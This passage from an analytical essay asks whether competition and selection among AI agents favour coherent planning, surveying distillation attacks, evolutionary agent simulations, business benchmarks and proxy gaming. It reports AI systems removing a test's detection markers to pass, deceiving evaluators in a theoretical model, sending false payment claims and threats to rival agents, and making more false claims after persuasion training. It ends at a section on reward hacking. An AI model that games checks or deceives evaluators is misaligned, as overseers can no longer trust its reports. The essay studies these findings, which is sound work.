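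This is probably because a good teacher makes few mistakes to correct. Between 14 and 19 percent of the examples made entirely by the teacher contained an uncorrected earlier error, compared with 83 to 85 percent of the examples where the teacher took over from the student. A company that collects only a rival's successful work may therefore get an agent that looks equally persistent until something goes wrong. It could avoid this by sending its own agent's failed attempts to the rival's model and asking it to continue.

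Longer examples may also help. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained on the longest examples passed 80 percent of their attempts, compared with 50 percent for agents trained on examples a quarter as long. But the test covered only five tasks, and results didn't improve steadily with length, since one of the two intermediate lengths did worse than a shorter one.

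None of these experiments tested whether students inherit consistent preferences, for example whether they avoid circular choices. They do show that copying outputs is much less exact than copying weights. A student may accidentally pick up a teacher's disposition without gaining the ability its developer wanted.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that stronger teacher models didn't reliably produce better students and that teachers from distant model families often did worse. A coherent model's advantages may therefore spread more easily to models that already resemble it.

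### Copying competitors' models

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs without permission. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The developers mainly wanted examples of agents coding, using tools and reasoning, which are the parts of Claude's behavior closest to persistence. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

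The numbers grew quickly. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). The agencies list variants of GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets alongside Claude. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost.

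Anthropic competes with these companies and favors restricting chip exports to China, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to copying. The number of exchanges also measures only how much the companies collected, not how much their models learned from it.

Anthropic thinks models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards. This fits Tang and Yen's finding that student models' compliance with harmful requests didn't follow their teachers'. Like a breeder, a company that chooses which outputs to collect can also leave out whatever it doesn't want.

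Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that by October, new defenses had reduced the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. If such defenses last, imitation between companies will slow and differences between their models will persist longer. But developers also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and defenses against outsiders don't affect that.

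### How long a lead lasts

One measure of how fast advantages spread is how long *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of capability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

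The table gives the lag for several models on the day their weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |

Other estimates are slightly longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. This measure is closer to persistence than a general index is. Closed models' task length doubles about every 5.5 months, so with a 4.4-month lead they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

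A developer that releases a model every quarter and has a three-month lead stays ahead for about one generation. If one system in ten is coherent and incoherent systems are at a 5 percent disadvantage, selection raises the coherent share by only about half a percentage point in one generation. Imitation could then spread the advantage to the rest of the industry long before selection had removed any developer.

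This comparison assumes that coherence spreads as fast as capability in general, which may be too optimistic. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. So developers may catch up fastest on what popular tests measure, and a kind of coherence those tests don't cover could take much longer to spread.

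A short lag also doesn't prove copying. Open-weight developers do their own research, and closed developers have stronger unreleased models. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag than Kimi K3, even though it came out three weeks after Anthropic announced that its defenses were working. Moonshot may have collected its data earlier, or may not have needed much.

### Many agents, few models

A *foundation model* is a general model that other companies build their products on. When most products depend on the same few, the result is a *monoculture*, a term that originally described fields planted with a single crop.

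*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, and arranged them in family trees. Each tree has a base model at its root, and each branch links a model to one derived from it, for example by fine-tuning. Counting trees gives a better estimate of the number of independent lineages than counting models. Even that estimate can be too high, because base models from different companies may have learned from the same teacher model.

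Models from separate trees can also behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Errors were substantially more correlated among models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also among more accurate models, which suggests that models' remaining mistakes become more alike as they improve.

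Shared ancestry is only one possible reason that models make the same mistakes. Some wrong answers are nearly right, as the study acknowledges, so two good models might both choose them even if they have nothing else in common. Either way, customers who switch from one accurate model to another may find that the new one makes many of the same mistakes.

It is less clear whether models also resemble each other when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, their answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters.

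Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, analyzed the answers in several ways and found that they don't. They also objected to the main comparison, with responses to unrelated requests, because any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

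For selection, the number of foundation models matters more than the number of agents. Imagine a million agents running on four models. If their coherence depends entirely on the weights, there are four lineages to choose from, and by the usual rule of thumb a trait needs an advantage of about 25 percent before selection outweighs luck. Adding another million agents changes nothing. (Copies that share weights can also all fail at once, whichever of them was the most coherent.)

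### What prompts, tools and fine-tuning add

Companies that use the same model can still build quite different agents. If 10,000 of them write prompts independently, and the prompts affect coherence, a 0.01 percent advantage is enough to reach the same threshold. That variation is also easy to pass on.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increases the diversity of models' responses, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that only changes in training would fix the lack of diversity. More diverse responses don't imply differences in coherence, but a company could also use a prompt to make its agent more coherent, by telling it to write down each decision and check the list before reversing one. Tools can help in the same way. For example, a list of past trades helps an agent avoid money pumps.

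Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the changes can be large. In Tang and Yen's experiment, fine-tuning with just 22 scenarios made two copies of one model differ greatly in how often they avoided harm. A customer comparing only their general test scores couldn't have told them apart. Similar training might make one copy much more coherent than another, although the experiment didn't test this.

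Distillation can also train behavior that came from a prompt into a model's weights. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, only the teacher had the written guidance, but the students learned to act on it without seeing it. If a company found a prompt that kept its agent on task, it could train that behavior into a model it controls, and every copy of that model would inherit it.

Companies that rent access to someone else's model often can't do this, and their prompts may outlast the models they were written for. A travel agency might have had a prompt that made its booking agent unusually consistent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic retired that model, the agency could still copy the prompt word for word, but it kept its advantage only if the next model responded to the prompt the same way.

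## Tournaments and simulated populations of artificial agents

Prompts are easy to copy and change, so researchers can breed agents by selecting and varying their prompts, then see how competition changes the agents. Experiments that breed competing artificial agents are much older than language models.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, the two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but in repeated play the other side can retaliate. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) recounts that a simple rule called Tit for Tat beat far more elaborate programs. Tit for Tat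 cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, so its behavior is perfectly repeatable even though it does no planning.

In the 1990s, researchers also let programs reproduce. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these systems. In Tierra, self-copying programs competed for processing time in a shared memory, and parasites evolved among them. Avida gave each program its own memory and rewarded programs for carrying out logical operations, and the programs evolved the ability to perform complex ones. Avida was closer to breeding than Tierra, because its designers chose what to reward. Tierra's designers set no task, and its parasites did well by exploiting other programs, not by planning.

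### A market where agents inherit only prompts

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents solve arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers ran the simulation ten times under each of three sets of rules.

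In two of the three, an agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer. The other did not penalize errors but charged 1 unit for every token the agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. Its replacement got a prompt that Claude had rewritten "with variation" from the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rules. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't adjust to the market on purpose.

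The original agents ran at a loss in both markets. In the first market, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even, but the original agents were right 37 percent of the time and lost about 215 units a round. Three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a newcomer. In the second market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, and the original agents wrote about 309.

The third set of rules was a neutral condition with no payments. Each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them. Prompts still varied and passed from parent to copy, but success did not affect which ones spread. Any change therefore had to come from chance or from how Claude tends to rewrite prompts.

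| Rules | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, this was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that Claude's rewriting favors careful working, which would be part of the transmission term in the Price equation. If the rise is real, rewriting could explain up to half of the 57-point gain in the runs where errors were fined. The share is probably smaller, because those runs replaced only 0.74 agents a round, compared with two in the neutral runs, so rewriting had fewer chances to change the prompts. Where tokens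 were charged, selection lowered accuracy, leaving it 57 points below the neutral level.

In the neutral condition, chance alone reduced 20 founding lineages to 6.7 on average, so the loss of most lineages isn't in itself a sign of selection. Charging for tokens reduced the number much further. In eight of its ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, so selection could act only on rewrites of that founder's prompt.

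Selection was fast because inaccurate agents went bankrupt within a few rounds. Each run with fines replaced about 19 agents, fewer than the population size, whereas a 5 percent disadvantage would need dozens of generations to have a comparable effect.

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though it never penalized errors. Across all 1,751 agents, the amount an agent wrote correlated with its accuracy at 0.82, so selection for short answers removed the written steps that made answers correct. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Prompts in the other market told agents to double-check their calculations.

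None of this required planning, since each round was a single problem unrelated to the others, and Pilgrim and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents' choices were consistent. They used one model and adjusted the population size and the rewriting instruction in a pilot beforehand. But the result is a clear warning about the target premise, because competition can strengthen or weaken a trait that isn't rewarded if it is tied to one that is.

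### Repeated dilemmas

Payne and Alloui-Cros revived Axelrod's tournament with language models as players. Most of their populations had 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic rules, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Everyone played everyone else, and after each move the match ended with a fixed probability. A strategy with N agents and an average score of F per move then received

N × (F / F̄)²

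agents for the next phase, rounded to a whole number, where F̄ is the average score across strategies. The table shows which strategies were most common by the fifth phase.

| Chance that a match ends after each move | Language models | Most common strategies, out of 24 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Older | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift 6; Grim Trigger 5 |
| 10% | Newer | Bayesian 7; OpenAI's model 3 |
| 25% | Newer | All still at 2 |
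| 75% | Newer | Google's Gemini 16; Suspicious Tit for Tat 8 |

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't. Grim Trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. The Bayesian program comes closest to a coherent planner. It estimates the probability that its opponent is using each of four strategies, updates these estimates after every move, and plays the best response to the most likely strategy. It did best in one of the tournaments with long matches, but it died out when matches averaged about 1.3 moves.

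In those very short matches, Gemini took into account the probability that the game would end and switched to defecting. Suspicious Tit for Tat did nearly as well without considering that probability, because it always opens by defecting. OpenAI's model kept trying to cooperate and was eliminated by the third phase. A planner and a one-line rule can therefore both survive the same selection, as long as they make the same move when it affects survival.

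Rounding partly explains the lack of any change at 25 percent. A strategy with two agents needed a score about 12 percent above average to gain a third, and could fall 13 percent below average without losing one. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) repeated each pairing with 20 random seeds, and found that a language model's lead over classic strategies grew as matches went on.

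Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The models had distinctive profiles, and Gemini was generally less forgiving than OpenAI's model. This is evidence of a settled, repeatable style of play, but it doesn't show whether a single ranking of outcomes explains the choices.

In an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) had 12 agents play a game in which one player gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined with GPT-4o.

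These are averages of five runs, and two of the Claude runs failed to develop cooperation. In those two, the first generation gave away 44 and 47 percent of its resources on average, compared with 50 percent or more in the other three. The experiment had no neutral condition, and new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, so the model's own tendencies may have produced some of the change that looks like an effect of selection.

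Claude's strategies also became more intricate. One from the tenth generation takes a weighted average of three earlier donations, sets upper and lower limits, and gives an extra 7 percent in the last 14 percent of rounds. The agents never knew how many rounds there would be, so they couldn't follow the instruction to give extra near the end. That instruction probably survived because it had no effect on their results, just as contradictions in a system's survey answers may survive if they never affect its work.

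### Harsher elimination

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied the strength of selection by changing how hard it was for agents to stay alive. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved around a grid, where they could gather food, trade, train or attack each other. Each turn used up a fixed amount of each agent's food, and an agent that ran out died.

When each turn used up 2 units, the agents completed 11 trades in one game and 12 in another. Trades peaked at 29 when each turn used up 5 units, then fell to 16 at 6 units and 8 at 7 units. At 8 to 15 units, games lasted only 5 to 12 turns, and most of the agents' actions were moves in search of food.

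Pasichnyk compares this to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, which holds that performance is best under moderate stress. But the game at a cost of 7 lasted 20 turns instead of 60, and its agents traded 0.40 times a turn, not much below the peak of 0.48. Most settings also had only one game. The experiment does show fairly well that very harsh elimination can kill agents before they have done anything that would distinguish a good strategy from a bad one. No strategy could spread, because dead agents had no successors and each game started afresh.

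The study also gives a reason to be careful with entropy, a standard index of variety. Entropy rose steadily with the cost of living, which Pasichnyk attributes to agents dying and leaving only a few actions to count, rather than to richer behavior.

### Programs that fight, and models that write them

In Core War, a 1984 game, programs called warriors share one computer's memory and try to crash each other. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write and modify warriors. In each round, they searched for a new warrior that could beat the champions of earlier rounds. They repeated the process from 96 starting points.

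Warriors bred against a single fixed opponent were narrow specialists that beat or tied only 28 percent of human-written warriors on average. Over successive rounds, the champions did better against human-written warriors they had not faced before. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

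Competition can push different lineages toward similar behavior, but the behavior wasn't planning. The best warriors tended to run many processes at once, because an opponent has to stop all of them to win.

Kumar and colleagues also counted cycles in which warrior A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The circularity is in the match results rather than in any warrior's preferences, but when such cycles are common, selection has no best type to converge on. Breeding each warrior against up to ten past champions instead of only the latest one reduced cycles by 77 percent.

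In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight language models, all from 2025, wrote programs that competed in six games, including poker, tank combat and Core War. Pairs of models faced each other in 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each and revised their programs between rounds. The models retained only what they had written in their own files, so a model had to leave itself notes to stick to a plan.

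Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the most tournaments, about 70 percent, but won no rounds against a program written by a human expert. OpenAI's o3 came a close third overall, though it worked much less carefully. In almost 80 percent of rounds, nothing it had looked at justified its changes, and it tested them in only about one round in five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56 percent of rounds, but it created more than 30 files per tournament and never reused 18 of them. Neither o3's unjustified changes and infrequent testing nor Claude Sonnet 4.5's unused files kept the models from doing well over 15 rounds.

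The models' behavior wasn't very repeatable, either. When Yang and colleagues compared ten tournaments between the same two models in one of the games, each model's programs differed more across tournaments with each round. They regard this as creativity, and it may well be, but it could also be seen as inconsistency by someone who wants the same result each time.

They also found that models recovered poorly from defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 percent of all rounds but less than a third of the rounds right after a loss. Some of this drop would appear even if the model recovered well, because most losses come against strong opponents and the next round is against the same opponent.

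The competition never eliminated a model, however often it lost. If it had, the choice of which model to eliminate would often have depended on luck. When six models played Core War together, the winner changed from one round to the next 48 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when two played.

### Simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* (2025) measured persistence, which it called long-term coherence, by having a language model run a simulated vending machine. Each step was easy, but performance often got worse over long runs.

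*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies a competitive version in which typically four agents run rival machines at the same location for a simulated year. Twelve models earned an average of $3,076 when they ran the business alone and $1,447 with rivals. The pressure of elimination was weak because each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to close only after ten days in a row of unpaid fees. An agent that never bought or sold anything would last about 260 days. Survival didn't track profit, and five of the twelve models lasted equally long with and without rivals.

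The agents could email each other, and Li and colleagues found 137 false claims about payments in their emails. The agents could have checked every claim against their bank records, and in 73 percent of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. They kept only 31.5 percent of the promises to transfer money or goods that they made in ordinary emails. Models that earned more on their own were no less likely to send emails with false claims, threats or other misconduct. The study didn't test whether agents that contradicted themselves lost business as a result.

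*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent models with a fixed rule. Each managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The rule restocks once a week and sets stock levels with a textbook formula that weighs lost sales against storage and waste. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average.

| Manager | Final assets, thousands of yuan | Spread between runs |
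|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 11% |
| Fixed rule | 211 | 1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 46% |

Three of the models were equally repeatable, yet one of them earned more than four times as much as another, excluding starting money. Persistence could even be harmful. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although some had stopped selling. It ordered 80 more units of one of these when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse.

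Which manager would spread depends on whether businesses or computing is scarce. A run with GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $240 in model fees, and one with DeepSeek cost about $3. An owner with only one business would pay the extra for GPT-6.1 Sol. If computing were the limit, the same $240 could run about 80 businesses with DeepSeek, which together would earn far more.

In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each run a cross-border shop ten times, starting with $80,000 each time. The models lost money in 51 percent of the runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finishing with an average of $188,488. Human experts wrote a program that used only information the models could also see, and it finished with $436,195. The program continually estimates demand and uses those estimates to coordinate prices, advertising and restocking.

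This is the best evidence from these contests that their rules can reward coherent planning. It isn't conclusive, because the program also contains its authors' knowledge of business, and Pan and colleagues didn't test how much of its lead came from coordination. The vending rule makes it harder to separate simple rules from coherent planners, because it is short and mechanical but comes from a calculation of expected profit, and its decisions are always consistent.

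### An experiment that would test the question

The table compares the studies of language models on what a test of selection for coherence would need.

| Study | Losers removed | Winners copied | Planning rewarded | Consistency measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Yes | Yes | A little | Style of play |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes | Yes | A little | No |
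| Pasichnyk | Yes | No | Somewhat | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | Yes, during the search | Yes | Little | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Similarity of code between runs |
| Li and colleagues | Only if bankrupt | No | Yes | False claims, broken promises |
| Shi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Spread of earnings |
| Pan and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |

None of these contests both copies its winners and clearly rewards planning, and the ones that copy winners reward little planning. A direct test would copy the winners of a contest that clearly rewards planning and measure the agents' consistency on tasks that don't affect which of them survive.

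An experiment could run 20 agents on the same model with different prompts, each managing a small business for weeks of simulated time. The setting could come from *CoffeeBench* (2026), in which six agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers and trade with each other for 90 simulated days. A single game can take thousands of actions per firm, so each round of the experiment would have to be shorter than a full game.

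After every round, two agents leave, and rewritten copies of two randomly chosen survivors replace them. The experimenter varies the strength of selection by changing only how the departing agents are picked. For each departure, the lowest earner leaves with probability q; otherwise, an agent picked at random leaves. Runs with q at 0 (the neutral condition), 25, 50 and 100 percent would all have the same turnover and amount of rewriting, unlike the three conditions in the simulated market.

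A separate copy of each agent takes tests unrelated to the business before the first round and after the last. One could be the ladder test, which checks that improving an outcome never makes a model less likely to choose it. Others could count circular preferences or repeat the same task many times. The founders should take each test twice, because copies can't inherit a difference between prompts that doesn't show up the second time.

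If competition selects for coherence, scores on these tests should rise with q. But they might also rise because the surviving prompts make agents better at everything, so the comparison should be between agents that do equally well on a separate test of general ability. A second market with the same removal rule but only short, unrelated jobs would show whether the effect depends on long-term planning. If profits rose with q but test scores didn't, competition would be improving the business without making the agents' choices more consistent in general.

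Ten runs at each strength would probably be too few. If final ladder scores varied by about 10 points between runs, ten runs would detect a true difference of 10 points only slightly more than half the time, while 25 would detect it more than 90% of the time. With 25 runs at each strength and 25 rounds per run, each market would take 50,000 agent-rounds. That is over three times as many as in Pilgrim and colleagues' whole experiment, and each round would be far more expensive than calculating a sum.

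Pilgrim and colleagues have published their evolved prompts, so an easier first step would be to give the ladder test to agents with the final prompts from each market. Written reasoning usually improved scores on that test, so charging for tokens may have made agents less consistent as well as less accurate. The effect could be small, since reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.6 only a little.

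## Whether competition rewards measured performance or coherence

The simulated market that charged agents for tokens selected for short answers, and accuracy fell as answers got shorter. Companies choosing between real AI agents face a similar risk, because they can seldom observe the trait they want and must rely on something easier to measure.

Watching agents closely takes a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Most selectors therefore rely on a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for what they want, such as a test score, a customer rating or a sales figure.

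### How far a proxy carries coherence with it

The Price equation gives the effect on a trait that nobody measures. If an agent's fitness rises in a straight line with its test score, and successors resemble their parents, then

change in average coherence / change in average score = Cov(score, coherence) / Var(score).

When both traits are measured in standard deviations, this ratio is their correlation. Selection that raises the average score by one standard deviation raises average coherence by 0.3 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.3, and lowers it if the correlation is negative. After Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, capability predicted circular preferences much better on Quora questions than on professional tasks. The same competition over capability could therefore remove many circular preferences or very few, depending on which choices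 matter.

Competition can also change the correlation. Suppose a score is the sum of a model's general quality, which has a standard deviation of 3 points across models, and its preparation for that particular test, which varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.95. If developers start to compete on preparation and its standard deviation rises to 6 points, the correlation drops to 0.45. The scores now mostly measure preparation, though they look as precise as before.

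### Two bookkeeping agents

A developer has to choose between two bookkeeping agents. The developer tests them on separate ledgers and accepts either "equipment" or "office supplies" as the category for a laptop. A real customer needs laptops to be in the same category in every ledger.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Single ledgers correct | 94% | 91% |
| Same category for the laptop in two ledgers | 70% | 98% |
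| Two-ledger jobs fully correct | 62% | 81% |

The last row multiplies the chances of getting each ledger right and of treating the laptop consistently, assuming they are independent. Agent B is much better for the customer, but the developer keeps agent A because it scores higher on single ledgers.

A longer test of the same kind makes this worse. Agent A scores higher about 79 percent of the time with 100 ledgers and more than 99 percent with 1,000. Adding two-ledger jobs works better, and agent B scores higher if they make up more than about 14 percent of the test. A test can therefore select for coherence without measuring it directly, as long as enough of the scored work depends on it.

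### Faster progress toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao analyze agent-directed evolution when the evaluator that chooses among variants is mistaken. The outdated lineage again starts by taking the first of two actions 40 percent of the time. It would grow fastest at 60 percent, but the evaluator favors variants closer to a different percentage.

By the evaluator's standard, the lineage improves just as fast as it would with a correct target, and trying more variants speeds up that improvement, but its real growth settles at a permanent loss. The table applies Lo and Zhao's formula to three mistaken targets. For comparison, the lineage was losing 8.1 percent a generation in logarithmic growth before it began to adapt.

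| Evaluator's target | Permanent loss of growth per generation | Generations until a correct lineage makes up half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.5% | about 1,800 |
| 50% | 2.0% | about 450 |
| 80% | 10.5% | about 90 |

With a target of 80 percent, the lineage ends up worse off than it started, although its evaluator records steady progress.

The last column shows how slowly selection on real results corrects the mistake when one member in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the right behavior. Small mistakes last longest because they put the mistaken lineage at only a small disadvantage. Selection would not correct the mistake if no lineage had the right behavior, or if evaluators also decided which lineages to copy.

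The theorem concerns how often a system takes one of two actions, so it applies to coherence only by analogy. Lo and Zhao also give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites and tests its own coding agents. One version was supposed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

### When deception adds to the score

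In Harris's model of self-designing programs, the people who allocate computing power may overrate some programs. A program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. If fitness has an upper limit and programs reliably leave locked copies of themselves, both parts rise to the highest levels that programs can reach.

Suppose capability can earn a program up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 2. A fully capable program then gets 10 units if it is honest and 12 if it is fully deceptive. Average fitness converges to 12, which only programs with maximum capability and deception can reach, so honesty disappears even though capability can earn five times as much as deception.

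This result depends on the two parts adding together and evolving independently. If each unit gained by deception reduced a program's capability by two units, the fittest programs would be honest. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective results instead of human judgment. Programs could still exploit flaws in an objective test, but they would gain nothing from deceiving people.

The same mathematics would apply to coherence if it added to fitness separately from capability, and even a small reward would eventually bring it to its maximum. For traits without a reward of their own, another of Harris's theorems is more relevant. It shows that, under similar conditions, the average usefulness of a population of programs to people converges to the average among the programs with the highest fitness. If coherence behaved the same way, a positive correlation between coherence and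 test scores across ordinary systems would not guarantee that competition makes systems more coherent. Coherence might rise with test scores up to a point and then fall among the very highest scorers, and the population would end up with the coherence of those highest scorers.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for buyers, voters and readers. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou trained the model on the version the majority preferred and, in one variant of the method, also on the audience's thoughts about both versions. A separate model checked the messages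 against the original product description, biography or news story.

The table shows results for the variant that used the audience's thoughts.

| Task and model | Wins against the original model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
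| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Some of the increases were tiny in absolute terms. In sales, Qwen made false claims in fewer than four more pitches per thousand after training, and it barely won more often. The gains in persuasion were not limited to the simulated audience, since real people in a test preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's 56 percent of the time.

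Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. We should expect this if accuracy changed only because of its correlation with popularity, since that correlation can differ between models and tasks.

El and Zou's experiment is good evidence that training on a proxy can change traits nobody intended to change. It isn't evidence that competition makes models less goal-directed, because El and Zou didn't measure coherence, and false claims aren't necessarily incoherent. A model that makes up a material to sell a watch case is disobeying its instructions, but it may be pursuing sales more consistently than before.

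### A leaderboard under pressure

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and a high rank brings publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

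Picking the highest of many scores partly rewards luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. If luck moves scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ, so a company that tests 27 of them also finds a better one, though only as judged by the Arena's visitors.

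Companies can also train on the questions visitors ask. About 7 percent of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word the next month. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the Arena, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
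|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. The training runs were short, and a language model judged the ArenaHard answers. Most of Singh's coauthors on the project's core team also work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. But the result clearly shows a score improving without improvement elsewhere.

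The Arena also barely tests persistence, since it limits questions to 12,000 characters and visitors usually judge a short exchange. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well models do long, consequential tasks. A developer that chose models by their Arena rank could select for persistence only to the extent that it correlated with pleasing answers.

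### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

One possible way to avoid these problems is to read models' written reasoning and select those that appear to be pursuing the right goal. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected to any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

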